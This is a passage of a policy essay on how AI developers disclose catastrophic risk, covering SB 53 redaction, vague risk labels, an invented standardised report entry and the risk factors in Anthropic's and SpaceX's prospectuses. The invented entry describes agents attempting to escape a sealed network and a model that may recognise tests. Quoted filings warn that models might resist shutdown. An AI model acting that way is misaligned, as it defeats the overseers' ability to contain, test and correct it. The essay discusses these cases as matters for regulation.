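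They admit that their boundary between risk and technology isn't sharp. A new method for making a model follow instructions is a safeguard, so they would want it shared with rivals. But it also makes the product better, which gives its owner a reason to keep it from rivals.

### Trade secrets and redaction

SB 53 lets a developer redact what it publishes, but the developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator can then ask for the full text later, but this doesn't help a reader who wants to know now whether a redaction protects sensitive technical details or hides something embarrassing.

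Most findings can be reported without explaining how to reproduce them. For example, a developer could write, "A rephrased request got past the biology filter in 5 of 1,000 tries, and we fixed the fault on 3 March." An official or a rival would learn a good deal from that, but an attacker would learn very little. Delaying publication also helps. People who find faults in ordinary software often tell the maker privately and publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days, by which time the maker should have repaired the fault. This works less well for a model that users have already downloaded, since its developer can't repair their copies.

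Trade secrets need a different rule. A company could try to claim a bad test result as a trade secret, since hiding it from customers may be commercially valuable. The Toxic Substances Control Act, the law in the DuPont case, largely prevents this for chemicals. A company generally can't keep a health and safety study confidential, though it can protect details of a manufacturing process that the study would reveal. An AI law could similarly let companies keep their training methods confidential but not their safety test results, except for details that would help an attacker.

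### What "low" leaves out

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the report, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. He then asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to the phrase, what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

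Developers' risk categories omit even more information. Suppose one company calls a risk low if the chance of an incident is under 1 percent a month, and another does so if it is under 1 percent a year. A chance of 1 percent a month comes to about 11 percent a year, so a "low" risk at the first company could be about 11 times one at the second.

They might also measure risk from different starting points. Some developers' frameworks measure how much a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. For example, the chance that somebody uses AI to make a weapon this year might be 2 percent with the models already on sale. If five companies then each release a model that adds one percentage point, the chance rises to 7 percent, but each company can truthfully call its own contribution low.

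A numerical risk estimate is less vague than a verbal one, but it may not show how confident the company is in it. One team might be confident that a risk is 2 percent. Another might think there is a 90 percent chance that the risk is 0.2 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 18.2 percent, which also averages 2 percent. A regulator should want more tests from the second team, because one good test could change its estimate a lot.

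Giving a risk estimate as a range helps if the company explains what the range means. "Between 1 and 10 percent" might mean that the company is 90 percent sure the true figure is in that range, or that its least worried employee chose 1 and its most worried chose 10. An official who has to calculate expected harm also needs a single best estimate, which may not be the midpoint.

Only a written argument shows where an estimate comes from. METR could reject one step in Anthropic's reasoning about automated research and accept others because Anthropic had written the steps down. But arguments are slow to read and hard to compare, and a well-written one can make a weak estimate look strong. A regulator would do best to ask for a number, a range and a short argument together.

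### A report that officials can compare

To compare developers, a regulator has to ask them all the same questions in the same terms. Fixed questions also make a missing answer obvious, whereas in a long essay it would be easy to miss. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, gives Anthropic a score of 0 on disclosing a model's five largest sources of usage data.

The entry below is invented, as are the company and its figures. The last column suggests who might see each part.

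| Field | Invented entry | Who might see it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An agent run by the developer breaks into a computer system belonging to someone else | Everyone |
| Time period | 1 January to 31 March 2027 | Everyone |
| Estimate | 4 percent before the latest tests, 8 percent after them | Everyone |
| Evidence | In 6 of 400 test runs, an agent tried to leave its sealed network; none got out | Regulator and developers in full; the public sees the counts |
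| Assumptions | About 50,000 runs in the quarter; the new network filter stays on; agents behave in tests as they do at work | Regulator in full; developers without the number of runs |
| Internal disagreement | Seven assessors chose 2, 5, 7, 8, 8, 10 and 30 percent; the one who chose 30 thinks the model recognises tests | Regulator, without names |
| What would change the estimate | An escape would raise it above 25 percent; a quarter with no attempts would lower it below 4 percent | Regulator |
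| Later check | An outside evaluator searches the logs by 30 April 2027 and files the result, even if nothing happened | Everyone |

The most useful part is the pair of estimates. The developer's odds of a break-in went from 1:24 to 1:11.5 (8 percent), so it treated the tests as roughly doubling them. An official who started at 20 percent can apply the same multiplier to her own odds and reach about 34 percent, which she couldn't do with the 8 percent alone. If she thinks the developer misread the tests, she can look at the six attempts and choose a different multiplier. The developer should file the first figure before running the tests so that it can't choose a flattering one afterwards.

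The seven separate answers matter because a single figure hides how they differ. The company reported the middle answer, 8 percent, while the average is 10 percent. More importantly, the assessor who chose 30 percent did so because she thinks the model recognises tests, which somebody can investigate. If she is right, the other six have been relying on much weaker evidence than they think.

An official will learn little from the check at the end alone, since a quiet quarter is likely at either 2 or 8 percent. But over 25 such entries at 8 percent, about two events should occur, and the official could begin to score the forecasts. A developer should pair any entry about a catastrophe with entries about lesser events like this one.

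### What happens to warnings written for investors

Securities law has long used written risk warnings. An American company must publish a prospectus before it sells shares to the public, and since 2005 most listed companies have also had to describe their main "risk factors" in their annual reports.

These warnings do inform investors. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) found that companies facing more risk described more of it, that they wrote most about the kinds they faced, and that share prices reflected the information. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured how often companies used particular names, places, dates and amounts, and found that markets reacted more strongly to the more specific filings and that analysts assessed those companies' risks more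 accurately.

Making risk warnings compulsory may have narrowed the differences between companies' warnings. In *Carrot or Stick?* (2016), Nelson and Pritchard found that when the warnings were voluntary, companies at greater risk of lawsuits listed more risk factors and revised the wording more often. Once the warnings became compulsory, other companies caught up, and the high-risk companies' warnings were no longer noticeably more informative.

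Even then, a change in wording can be revealing. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, compared companies' reports from one year to the next and found that the shares of companies that changed their text later did worse than those of companies that repeated it. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Investors hardly reacted when the reports came out, apparently because few had compared the two versions. A regulator that receives quarterly summaries from a handful of AI developers could easily compare each summary with the previous one.

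Companies' warnings about AI have so far been weak. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) cites a count in which 56 percent of the 500 largest American companies named AI as a risk in their annual reports. It also cites an academic study that found such warnings superficial and formulaic. The paper's own review covered more than 7,800 announcements about AI on Form 8-K, which companies use to report important events between regular reports, and found about two-thirds overwhelmingly positive.

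Their remedy copies a cybersecurity rule the SEC adopted in 2023. A company would have to report a material AI incident within four business days and describe its management of AI risks every year. The SEC would issue guidance on what counts as material, and prosecute misleading claims. Strauss and colleagues also wanted to reverse a 2012 law that made it easier for large companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to stay private. That request is now partly moot because SpaceX, which owns xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026 and Anthropic followed in November. OpenAI does not plan to list until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, and has filed its draft prospectus only confidentially.

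A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts weigh both its probability and its size. So a duty to report material AI incidents would raise the same difficulty as SB 53's "materially increased catastrophic risk", because a sincerely optimistic company would find fewer incidents material.

In *Omnicare* (2015), which dealt with sincere optimism in prospectuses, the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion isn't false merely because it turns out wrong, but that it can mislead if the company omits facts about how it reached it. A company that said it believed its safeguards were adequate could be liable if it had never tested them. But the Court added that a company needn't mention every doubt, such as one junior lawyer's disagreement with six senior colleagues. By that standard, the company in the invented entry could probably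 leave out the assessor who chose 30 percent.

A stock market listing also affects what a developer can tell its rivals. Under a rule from 2000, a listed company generally can't give selected investors material news before everyone else unless they agree to keep it confidential. Google and Amazon own Anthropic shares and build competing models, so a listed Anthropic would probably need such an agreement before privately warning them of an alarming result.

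### What Anthropic and SpaceX told investors

Anthropic's public prospectus of October 2026 devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) devotes 38 pages to them. Listing a risk helps protect a company if investors later sue, so a cautious lawyer lists nearly everything, and the difference in length doesn't show that Anthropic is more worried.

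Some of Anthropic's warnings are still striking. The company wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist being shut down. It also warned that a model's awareness of being tested creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", as Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*. The damages from a catastrophe might be too large for the company to insure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic described its model releases as judgement calls that it can't guarantee to get right.

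Anthropic's 2025 report on its Claude 4 models covered dangerous capabilities test by test, with separate results for tasks such as training a language model and breaking into a network. The company's August 2026 risk report rated one kind of danger "low" and gave the reasoning. An official could compare those results with next year's, but she could do much less with a warning that something "could" happen.

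Wang and Soni compare the prospectus with an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years above 10 percent. His estimate and Anthropic's "low" rating cover different things, so they may not conflict as badly as they seem to. Ten percent over a decade is about 1 percent a year if the danger is constant, and it includes every company's future models, whereas Anthropic's rating concerns only its own current ones. Because the event and time period are left open, nobody can tell whether the two statements come from the same beliefs or very different ones.

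thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the prospectus plays down the danger "quite a lot" and makes Anthropic sound as much as possible like an ordinary company. At SpaceX the difference between the company's filing and its chief executive's statements runs the other way. Musk called data centres in space "a no-brainer", while the company told investors that they might never be commercially viable, as Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* reports. A prospectus can therefore be more or less alarming than what a company's leader says in public, depending on which impression would cost the company more.

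The strongest argument for using these documents is the penalty for getting them wrong. Investors who buy shares in an offering can sue over a materially misleading prospectus and recover much of what they lost. Anthropic's offering raised about $81 billion, so its liability could far exceed SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million.

### Losses to investors and harm to the public

Those penalties protect people who bought shares, so a prospectus describes harm to everyone else by its effect on the company. Anthropic warned that models might develop faster than its safety measures, which "could adversely affect our business". SpaceX's filing likewise described sexual images that users had made with xAI's chatbot, Grok, some depicting children, as a risk of lawsuits and of losing access to some markets. One group of researchers put the number of sexual images at about 3 million, according to Reuters'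 *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market access*. The company set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, according to a machine-written summary in OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026). That is about 0.03 percent of the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX was seeking, so a sensible investor might hardly have noticed it.

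The gap widens as the harm grows. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that does $500 billion of damage, of which the company would pay or lose $50 billion. The public's expected loss is $5 billion and the shareholders' is $0.5 billion. If there is also a 20 percent chance that a rival's better model will cut the company's value by a tenth, shareholders expect to lose $30 billion from competition. They should care 60 times as much about the rival as about the disaster, even though customers who switch to a better model aren't harmed.

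Investors tend to ask about what affects their money. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that an investor group sent a letter complaining about what SpaceX had left out about xAI, in which it asked about testing xAI's assets for a fall in value.

A share price also doesn't show what investors think of the worst risks. Anthropic's shares ended their first day 17 percent above the offer price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), after weeks of headlines about its existential warnings. The buyers may have thought those warnings were overblown, but even an investor who agreed with Hubinger would have had little reason to value the shares less. As thezvi remarks in comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, the two perform identically if AI kills everyone, and shares in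 any other company would do no better.
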